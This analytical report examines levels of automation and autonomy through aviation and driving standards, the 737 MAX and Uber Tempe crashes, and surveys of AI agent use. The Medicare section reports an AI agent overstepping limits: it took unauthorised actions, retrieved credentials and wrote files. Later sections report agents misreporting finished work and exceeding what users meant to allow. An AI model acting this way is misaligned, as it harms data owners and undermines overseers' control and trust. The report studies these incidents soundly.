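Suppose an airline defines four levels of automation. The lowest is flying by hand, the next adds the automatic throttle, the next adds the autopilot, and the highest lets the flight management computer guide the aircraft along the whole route. A pilot who turns on the autopilot but works the throttle by hand doesn't fit any of these levels. Neither does a pilot who flies by hand while following the computer's guidance on a display. Three devices that can each be on or off allow eight combinations, and the four levels cover only half of them.

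The revised policies let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. Because the airlines found the problem through training and daily flying, their experience is better evidence about real work than most experiments. But an airline may drop a rule just because it is awkward, so we can't conclude that the levels made flying less safe.

The drilling engineers who did not find levels of automation useful at their 2014 workshop had already discussed them at five or six earlier meetings. Clinton Chapman, a software architect who spoke at the workshop, said that levels were an abstraction and not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation. Jamieson and Skraaning think that levels may help with a first sketch of a system but not with the detailed design. Kaber might not object much, since he recommends levels mainly for the first stage of design.

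Jamieson and Skraaning chose both examples to argue against levels of automation, and an industry satisfied with its levels would have less reason to say so. The car industry still uses them.

### The six driving levels

SAE International, an engineers' association, defines the levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. The levels divide the work of steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the road between the driver and the automated system.

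| Level | SAE's name | What the car does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Gives warnings or intervenes briefly, at most | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and takes over when necessary |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives itself in certain conditions | Takes over when the car requests it |
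| 4 | High driving automation | Drives itself in certain conditions and deals with its own failures | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

The scale measures different things at different points. Up to level 2, a higher number means the car performs more functions. Between levels 2 and 4, the main change is who watches the road and who takes over after a failure. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in where and when the car can drive. A slow shuttle on its own track and a taxi in a busy city can both be at level 4, although the taxi's driving task is much harder.

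Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, object that the levels of driving automation describe what the automation does and neglect how the driver and the car work together. They are most worried about level 2, where the driver gets whatever tasks the engineers couldn't automate. The driver also has to judge when the system is safe to use and take over immediately if it isn't. Canellas and Haga compare this to a two-person assignment in which only your partner has the instructions, but you may have to finish the job without warning and you get all the blame if it fails. When they wrote, Teslas at level 2 had been in five of the six fatal crashes involving automated vehicles.

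SAE defends J3016 by saying that it only provides a vocabulary and "imposes no requirements". Since 2018, SAE has also stated in the standard that the level numbers are labels and don't rank cars by merit or sophistication. This is a good reply to the charge that the levels caused the Tesla crashes, because Tesla could have built the same car without the standard, and its drivers would have had the same out-of-the-loop problem.

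That reply is weaker against complaints about how governments use the levels. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration adopted them, and according to Canellas and Haga, level 2 was the highest that many states allowed without formal regulation. They also point out that manufacturers assign a feature's level based on what they intend it to do, and that nobody measures the level. A company can therefore influence which rules apply to its car by how it describes the driver's job. They report that Sheridan himself considers the driving levels a poor fit for their purpose.

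Jamieson and Skraaning add that the standard leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though these control a car's speed and steering.

Critics of levels of automation often cite fatal accidents, but an accident involving automation isn't necessarily caused by a misunderstanding of automation. To blame an accident on confusing automation with autonomy, we would need evidence that someone responsible confused the two and would otherwise have acted differently. Judging this requires knowing what the machine could do, what its makers permitted it to do, and what the people around it knew.

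### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and the crashes together killed 346 people. Canellas and Haga cite them as a failure of interaction between people and automation, and the official investigations largely support that description.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too large, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up.

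MCAS was very simple. It took the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors and could not distinguish a dangerously high nose from a broken sensor. On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high.

Boeing nevertheless let MCAS do a great deal. The first version could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time, but during development Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS would also work at low speeds. If the pilots reversed the movement with the switches on their control columns, MCAS stopped, but it started again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a large angle. On earlier 737s, pilots could stop a runaway stabiliser by pulling back on the column, but this didn't stop MCAS. Pilots could still disconnect the stabiliser's motor with two other switches, so MCAS didn't have full authority in the National Research Council's sense, but only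 a crew that worked out what was happening would know to use them.

The Lion Air pilots had little chance of working out what MCAS was doing, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. Boeing assumed that any crew would recognise a runaway stabiliser and respond correctly within seconds. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Boeing for testing this by simulating the stabiliser's movement without the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off. The Lion Air crew also had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings.

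Another Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. With an extra pilot in the cockpit, they disconnected the motor and landed safely. Their flight suggests that the software did not make a crash inevitable whenever a sensor was bad, and it shows how much depended on the crew.

Knowing about the danger wasn't always enough either. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to disconnect the stabiliser's motor. The Ethiopian Airlines crew did so, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual wheel. They apparently reconnected the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

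MCAS had no autonomy by this report's working definition, because Boeing's engineers had specified the sensor, the threshold and the movement. Boeing underestimated the power of an ordinary automated function and the work it would create for pilots. This mistake is much closer to the substitution myth than to confusion about autonomy. Nothing suggests that anyone at Boeing mistook MCAS for an autonomous system, or that a better understanding of autonomy would have helped.

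MCAS ranks near the top of the ten-level scale because it acted without asking the pilots or notifying them. A reviewer who saw that ranking might have asked why the pilots had so little information. But raising the size of each movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, about a fourfold increase, would not have changed the ranking.

The investigations explain the crashes better than any theory of levels does. Indonesia's investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor, and criticised maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a US House committee put more weight on commercial pressure. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so it had a strong reason to treat MCAS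 as a minor change.

Boeing's fix also had nothing to do with autonomy. The new software compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, and never moves the stabiliser so far that the pilots can't counter it with the control column.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own self-driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

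| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The system reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification changed several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object again and planned to steer around her |
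| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when the radar detected her and 39 mph when it hit her. At 44 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 28 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.4 seconds without braking. A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would therefore have left enough room to stop, even allowing time for the brakes to take effect.

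The system failed to make that prediction because it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it could detect her but couldn't calculate that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The robot arm that pulled towards the notepad had a similar problem, because its designers hadn't included the drawer among the user's possible goals.

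Uber let the system steer, accelerate and brake in normal driving but restricted it in emergencies. To avoid sudden braking for harmless objects, Uber had the system delay emergency braking by one second, which gave it time to check whether the danger was real and gave the operator a chance to take over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it braked hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it slowed the car gradually.

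Uber also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, so the two wouldn't interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The SAE levels don't cover this feature, so switching it off didn't change the car's level.

Uber's car is an example of both over-trust and under-reliance in Bradshaw and colleagues' sense. Uber gave the system more freedom in ordinary night driving than its ability to recognise people justified, but did not use emergency braking that could probably have saved Herzberg's life. Reducing the car's overall level of automation would have addressed the over-trust but not the unused braking.

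The operator, who was the last safeguard against a collision, was watching a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road, and thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising operators badly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one several months before the crash. It recorded operators on camera but rarely checked the recordings.

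It isn't clear that anyone confused automation with autonomy. Uber's engineers knew the car couldn't yet drive safely by itself, so they put a person in it. But they wrongly assumed that someone with almost nothing to do for hours would be ready to act within a second or two. Psychologists had been warning against that assumption for decades, and their warnings apply to ordinary automation as well.

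The distinction did matter earlier, in a legal dispute. In December 2016, Uber began testing cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required for autonomous vehicles. It argued that the cars weren't autonomous under state law because a person had to monitor them. California revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which had far fewer rules. The Safety Board later listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash.

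This is the closest the Tempe case comes to supporting the claim that confusing automation with autonomy causes harm. But Uber had a commercial interest in its reading of the law, so that reading looks more like a strategy than a misunderstanding. It is also far from certain that California's rules would have prevented the crash, since a permit would not have changed how the software classified a woman with a bicycle. The case suggests that regulators shouldn't let a company avoid oversight of its software by promising that a person will watch it.

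After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on during tests and went back to using two operators. Canellas and Haga mention that the company also installed a new system to detect inattentive operators. A better detector would help catch operators looking at their phones, but it can't ensure that an operator who is watching the road is also thinking about it.

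### The Medicare data portal

Boeing's engineers could have written down everything MCAS would do, but nobody could have done that for the OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government website on 19 June 2026. The website publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that its models had accessed several government sites in ways they weren't authorised to.

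The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI was training and testing internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that, by the company's account, OpenAI had asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria and expected it to use published statistics.

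*OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (Anews, 2026) reports that when the model had difficulty getting the figures, it took unauthorised actions that gave it access to non-public material. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. The defence minister said the portal didn't contain patients' medical histories or individual claims (Jose and Thomas, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, 2026).

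The model could clearly do more than look up statistics. Its permissions are harder to say, because permission can mean what OpenAI had authorised or what the model's surroundings made possible. OpenAI had authorised it to use public information, but its tools and internet connection allowed it to do much more. The model went beyond its autonomy under this report's working definition, which counts only permitted freedom. A designer who recorded only the authorised freedom would have missed the additional freedom that caused the trouble.

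The people responsible didn't know about the breach while it was happening. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI began reviewing past runs after its agents caused another incident in July, at the AI company Hugging Face, and had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox for security reports at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff opened the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent.

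ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". The government's systems hadn't detected the breach either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why.

This is the best of the three cases for the claim that people underestimate autonomy, because the machine did something that nobody had specified or prepared for. But there is little evidence that OpenAI had confused autonomy with automation. A company that trains agents to find their own way to an answer presumably understands that they will choose their own actions. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying that it had seen early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways before the Hugging Face incident.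 If it had seen those signs by 19 June, it either underestimated how serious the behaviour could become or responded too slowly.

One rival explanation is a fault in alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. Training may have been more reliable at rewarding the model for finding answers than at discouraging unauthorised methods. A model with this fault would be most likely to break the rules when the permitted methods failed, which is roughly what happened. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the designers could have understood autonomy and still trained a model that misbehaved.

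Poor security is another explanation. The portal had a vulnerability, and the model had more internet access than its task required. OpenAI has since added network restrictions and monitoring, which are sensible precautions for any program that might misbehave. An engineer who thought of the agent as unreliable automation would have had good reason to take these precautions in June.

Albanese said that the agent had met blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer". A defiant agent could behave this way, but so could a program that treats a refusal as one more technical obstacle. The phrase therefore doesn't help much in deciding whether the problem was the model's aims or a failure to teach it what a refusal means.

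Some agents have also treated routine instructions as wider permission than people meant to give. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while booking classes for its user.

The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the Medicare breach. It plans to make AI companies report such incidents and to create a regulator that can penalise them, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. But it released only the recommendations, not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so outsiders have to rely mostly on OpenAI for an explanation of what went wrong.

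That explanation has already changed once. In an email of 10 September, OpenAI said that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, it said publicly that the model had retrieved some. The company may have learned more in the meantime, but the change is a good reason to treat early accounts of such incidents as provisional.

### Hindsight and missing counts

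Uber added the one-second delay because its system raised false alarms, and braking hard for something like a plastic bag may cause a rear-end crash. Anyone who reads the Tempe timeline already knows that the object is a person and that the car will hit her, which makes 5.6 seconds seem long and the delay seem reckless. To judge the delay fairly, we would need to know how many crashes it prevented as well as the one it made worse.

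Accident reports rarely include such counts, because investigators start from something that went wrong. A rare exception is the flight before the Lion Air crash, whose crew had the same faulty sensor and landed safely. Investigators examined that flight closely only because the next one crashed. Other people may well be catching machines' mistakes all the time without anyone writing a report.

Counts can be very useful when they exist. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA used what it knew about the fault and the expected size and lifetime of the MAX fleet to estimate that, without a fix, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over several decades. This estimate was a far better basis for a decision than one accident, but the FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash followed within months.

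AI agents are run so many times that a rate alone can mislead. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. If there were two billion, and one in 100 million led to a serious breach, the company could truthfully say that breaches almost never happen even though there had been 20. A designer could not tell from either the rate or the count how often people had been unprepared for what an agent did, since most surprising actions are probably harmless.

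Counts of published incidents are even harder to interpret. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 come from documents Anthropic published about its own models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that looks for incidents and publishes them will appear more often in the collection, so these counts don't mean that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often. METR also warns that many public accounts contain too little information to interpret easily. According to Engadget, OpenAI says that AI developers don't yet have a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour.

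Investigators also tend to look for causes that someone can fix, such as a faulty sensor, a missing page in a manual or a badly supervised operator. They have little reason to ask whether an engineer misunderstood autonomy, so the absence of such misunderstandings from their reports is only weak evidence that they didn't matter. Better evidence would come from asking designers, before anything goes wrong, what they expect a machine to do in situations they haven't planned for, then comparing their answers with what it does.

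## Surveys and usage records: how much autonomy people see in machines and how much they allow

Surveys and usage records are the closest substitutes for comparing people's predictions about a machine with what it does. Surveys measure what people believe about a machine, and usage records show how much they let it do. The two can differ, since someone may distrust an AI agent in principle and still approve all its requests.

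### Workers who call a machine a teammate

Lyons and colleagues describe a study in which researchers asked workers about technologies they considered intelligent. About a third of the workers called their technology a teammate. The researchers asked these workers for their reasons, and asked those who saw only a tool what would have to change. Four coders then sorted the answers into themes, which largely matched six qualities from an existing model of "teammate-likeness":

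- Agency: the machine can act when and how it chooses.
- Benevolence: it seems to have the person's interests at heart.
- Interdependence: its work and the person's work depend on each other.
- Communication: it exchanges more than bare commands and data.
- Synchrony: it and the person share an understanding of the job.
- Team focus: it seems to care about the relationship as well as the task.

Many workers also mentioned humanness, although it isn't clear whether they meant something separate from these six.

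Researchers later turned the qualities into rating scales and tested the scales with written stories. Readers gave higher ratings to a technology described as having many of these qualities than to one described as having few. Readers who saw more interdependence, communication and team focus also felt more committed to the technology.

This test is fairly easy to pass, because people who have just read that a machine is considerate will probably rate it as considerate. Passing it doesn't show that users of a real machine would judge that machine correctly. Agency is the only one of the six qualities that has much to do with autonomy, and it wasn't among the three linked to commitment.

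The one-third figure also can't show whether people underestimate autonomy, because a worker who calls a machine a tool may be right, as with a label printer. To identify mistakes, the researchers would have needed to know what each machine could do and was allowed to do.

*Can Machine Learning be a Good Teammate?*, by Blaha and Morris, reports on a larger survey of more than 1,100 users of commercial smart technology. These users wanted a machine teammate to be reliable, competent and communicative, to do its own tasks, and to help when someone is overloaded. A machine that helps without being asked needs some freedom to act, so these users may want more autonomy than they would say if asked directly. This survey has the same limitation as the smaller one, since it covers what makes a good teammate and not whether people understand the machines they have.

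### Drivers who think the car drives itself

Surveys of drivers mostly find that they overestimate their cars' autonomy. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, surveyed regular users of three driver-assistance systems that all require the driver to keep watching the road (600 users, according to Claims Journal). IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Users also said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted.

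These drivers give their cars more freedom than the cars' abilities justify. But the figures vary widely across three broadly similar systems, which suggests that much depends on how each system behaves, how its maker sells it and who buys it. If people generally confused automation with autonomy, the figures would probably be similar.

Product names may lead some people to overestimate driver-assistance systems. Work Truck's *Drivers Overestimating Safety Tech Capabilities* (2018) reports an AAA survey in which four in ten Americans overestimated the systems because of names like Autopilot and ProPILOT. But ProPILOT users were the least likely to treat their cars as self-driving, so the name can't be the whole explanation. Extreme beliefs are rare. InsideEVs' *IIHS* reports that in another of the Institute's surveys, 6% of participants thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot,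 and 3% thought so of rival systems.

One widely reported survey figure is weaker evidence of confusion about driver assistance than it looks. Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2021) says a survey by MIT researchers showed that most vehicle owners think driver assistance makes a car fully self-driving. Respondents chose from seven definitions of "self-driving", and Streetsblog California's *Study* (2021) reports that 55% chose descriptions better suited to driver assistance. But one of these was a system that does most of the driving in some situations and might ask the driver to take over, which is close to SAE's level 3. Someone can also use "self-driving" loosely and still know when to hold the wheel.

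A questionnaire can also hide people's confusion about automation by defining the terms for them. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) covers trust and perceived safety at different levels of automation. The questionnaire defines each level, and the definition of level 2, for example, says that the driver is still expected to be in control at all times (AAA Foundation, full brief, 2026). This is a good way to track attitudes over several years, but it can't show how many drivers would have known the definition without help.

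### How much initiative workers want from AI

*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,534 people at Microsoft about what they want in a co-worker. Of these, 732 rated 75 qualities in a human co-worker, and the other 802 rated the same qualities in an AI. Workers disagreed about whether an AI should take initiative, show warmth or take responsibility for the outcome of its work.

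People at a company where AI tools are routine disagree about how much autonomy they want AI to have, judging by their views on initiative, the quality closest to autonomy. Those who want less may know that an AI could rearrange a project by itself and still prefer that it didn't, particularly if they would have to answer for the result.

### Measuring an agent's freedom

Usage records avoid some of the problems of surveys. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the best-known analysis of such records, covers millions of interactions. Much of it concerns Claude Code, an agent that uses Anthropic's Claude models to write and run software. Anthropic looked at how long the agent worked before stopping, how often users let it act without approving each action, and how often they interrupted it.

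A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, as the number of users doubled.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
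|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent could act without any approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

As users gain experience, they more often approve everything in advance and also interrupt more often, although the first seems to give up control and the second to take it back. Anthropic's plausible explanation is that beginners check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If a session has four turns and interruptions are independent, interrupting 5% of turns means interrupting about 19% of sessions, and interrupting 9% of turns means about 31%.

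Other explanations are possible. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some beginners may not have found the setting that changes this. People who dislike working with an agent will rarely reach 750 sessions, so the most experienced users are mostly people who like it. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. The records also can't show whether anyone was watching during the roughly 90% of turns that nobody interrupted.

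Anthropic also had Claude rate almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. The ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10, measured autonomy in the sense of independence from human direction and oversight. Routine checks that a computer system was still working averaged 8.0, and automatic meeting reminders 7.6. Both are probably automation by this report's working definition, since a designer could specify them completely. These records are therefore good evidence of how much supervision people give up, but not of how often agents face situations nobody foresaw.

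### Unused capability or sensible caution

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models can handle more autonomy than people let them exercise. It points out that the longest turns grew steadily, whereas one would expect them to jump with each new model if capability alone determined their length. But Anthropic was also improving the product every day, and users were bringing it more ambitious tasks, so the steady rise is weak evidence that the models could handle more autonomy than they were given.

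Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This could mean that people had been intervening too much, but it could equally mean that the agent improved and people sensibly intervened less.

The comparison with capability tests is weaker still. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, whereas the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. But as Anthropic acknowledges, METR's figure measures how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs. An agent that finishes five hours of human work in half an hour wouldn't need a longer turn. Most people also shouldn't leave an agent alone with a task it fails half the time.

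OpenAI's records are better evidence because they can be used to compare groups of people using the same agent. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, an agent for programming and other office work. The table gives figures for the week before 11 June 2026. A "skill" is a reusable set of instructions for a task.

| Codex users | Individual accounts | Other organisations | OpenAI staff |
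|---|---|---|---|
| Never ran two agents at once | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Used at least one skill | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Nearly 29% of OpenAI's staff who used Codex ran five or more agents at once at some point that week. At the 99th percentile, a user's agents worked a combined 71 hours a day, about as much as three agents running around the clock. The median was 2.5 hours, so even at OpenAI most users weren't running agents continuously.

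Other users have begun giving AI much longer tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users gave Codex at least one task that would have taken an experienced person eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6% did. An AI model estimated these times from a small sample of users, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

The gap between OpenAI's staff and outside users suggests that many people could do more with the agent they already have. But OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, get training and work for a company that encourages them to use agents. A customer who has to pay for each extra agent, or who has nobody to review its work, may be right to run only one. The study measures how much work agents did but not how much of it was worth doing. Anthropic and OpenAI sell agents, so both have a commercial interest in finding that people should use them more freely.

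How much people delegate also varies with their expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert. Novices' sessions ended in a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. Novices who can't tell whether a result is right have good reason to hand over less at a time.

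Even an expert can have good reason to approve each action individually. Suppose a check takes ten seconds, one action in 1,000 is a serious mistake, and each mistake takes ten hours to repair. Without checks, repairs take an average of 36 seconds per action, so a check that catches every mistake saves a net 26 seconds. If the person reads so hastily that the check catches only a quarter of mistakes, it saves nine seconds of repairs, less than the ten it takes. And if the person can undo any mistake in a minute, checking each action takes more time than it saves, however carefully they do it.

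Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions by other companies' agents were irreversible. That supports giving agents more freedom for most actions, though in a sample of almost a million it still means about 8,000 irreversible ones. Many people probably leave useful capability unused, especially when agents are new to them. Nobody can say how much of this comes from underestimating the agents, because the records don't show how much harm a mistake would have done each user or how likely the user was to catch it.

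### Actions that nobody reads

People can also underestimate how much freedom they have given an agent. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of engineers who use AI coding assistants, describes one who was alarmed to realise in the middle of a session that the agent could run scripts on his own computer. Other engineers in the study had restricted their agents' permissions, so the mistake isn't universal.

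Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about what they let coding agents do. They had planned to ask about autonomy using the five user roles in Feng and colleagues' scale, which run from operator to observer. People who tried out the questionnaire found the roles hard and slow to interpret, so the researchers used a simple rating from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work) instead. The trial was small, but it suggests that the scale may not work well for helping people understand their own role, which is what it was meant to do.

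Developers gave agents the most freedom in testing and documentation and the least in planning. But the kind of work explained only 2% of the variation in their ratings, while differences between developers explained 28%. If people set an agent's freedom mainly by what could go wrong, the kind of work should have explained more. However, the categories of work were broad, and the two factors together left most of the variation unexplained.

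The survey also covered seven kinds of action for which an agent might need approval. The share of developers who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading secret files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, and 64% did so for at least one kind of action. Approving a familiar command this way may be reasonable, so these percentages don't measure how many developers made mistakes.

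Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions than other developers. Among the careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Reviewing the code can't replace reviewing the actions, because an agent that reads a password file may leave no trace of it in the code.

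Ignorance doesn't explain most of this behaviour. About two thirds of developers were very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets and excessive permissions. Among those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combined 18 interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners, found that how closely people checked agents depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of an action.

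A person can overrate an agent's competence while underrating how much it is free to do. For example, a developer might believe an agent's message that a program is finished when part of it is missing, and not realise that the agent was free to read customer records while writing it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. About a third of the developers (65 of 202) did not carefully review most of the code and also often approved some kind of action without close review. Their behaviour fits this combination of mistakes, though some may have been working on projects where neither mistake mattered.

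Correcting one of these beliefs doesn't necessarily correct the other. A developer who learns that agents write bad code may start reading the code but leave the permissions unchanged. Many of the careful code reviewers did this.

The survey supports the claim that people are often unprepared for what an agent might do, but it suggests that this is usually because they don't check rather than because they don't know. It relies on developers' own accounts, which nobody compared with records of what they approved. The researchers also kept only 203 of 583 submissions, excluding 251 because people had finished suspiciously fast.

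### The work of supervising

Of the developers surveyed, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of the ten supervision activities in the survey very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both. Developers most often found it demanding to understand code they hadn't written and to keep track of changes across files, sessions and agents. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) described a similar problem, in which automating a process leaves its operators with difficult monitoring work.

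Developers stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Similarly, in Anthropic's records, users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction, and Claude most often stopped by itself to offer a choice between approaches. Claude also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so harder work should involve more coordination.

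It's less clear that developers fail to expect the effort of supervision. Those who call it demanding have noticed the effort, at least once they have tried it. The best evidence that people misjudge it comes from an experiment that Wu and colleagues cite, in which experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had made them faster when they had taken 19% longer. Those tools were much weaker than today's, so the 19% is out of date. But if people can be that wrong about their own time, the 83% who report a lighter workload may be partly wrong too.

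The extra work may also fall on someone else. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a survey of American desk workers in which 38% had received "workslop", poor AI-generated work that a colleague passes on. Recipients estimated spending 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. The same session might appear as a success in the sender's usage record, so even perfect records of agent use would not show the recipient's extra work.

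Overlooked coordination is probably the best supported of the three kinds of underestimation. The coordination work is well documented, and people have been badly wrong about how much time they were saving. But nearly all these surveys cover people who already use agents, so evidence from before they start is still missing.

Wu and colleagues also asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. Two thirds of the 175 usable answers mentioned more reliable work, while 59% mentioned being able to see what the agent does, limit it or undo it. Visibility and limits are close to what Johnson and colleagues call observability and directability. A developer who could undo an agent's actions could safely leave many more of them unchecked, even if the agent were no more capable.
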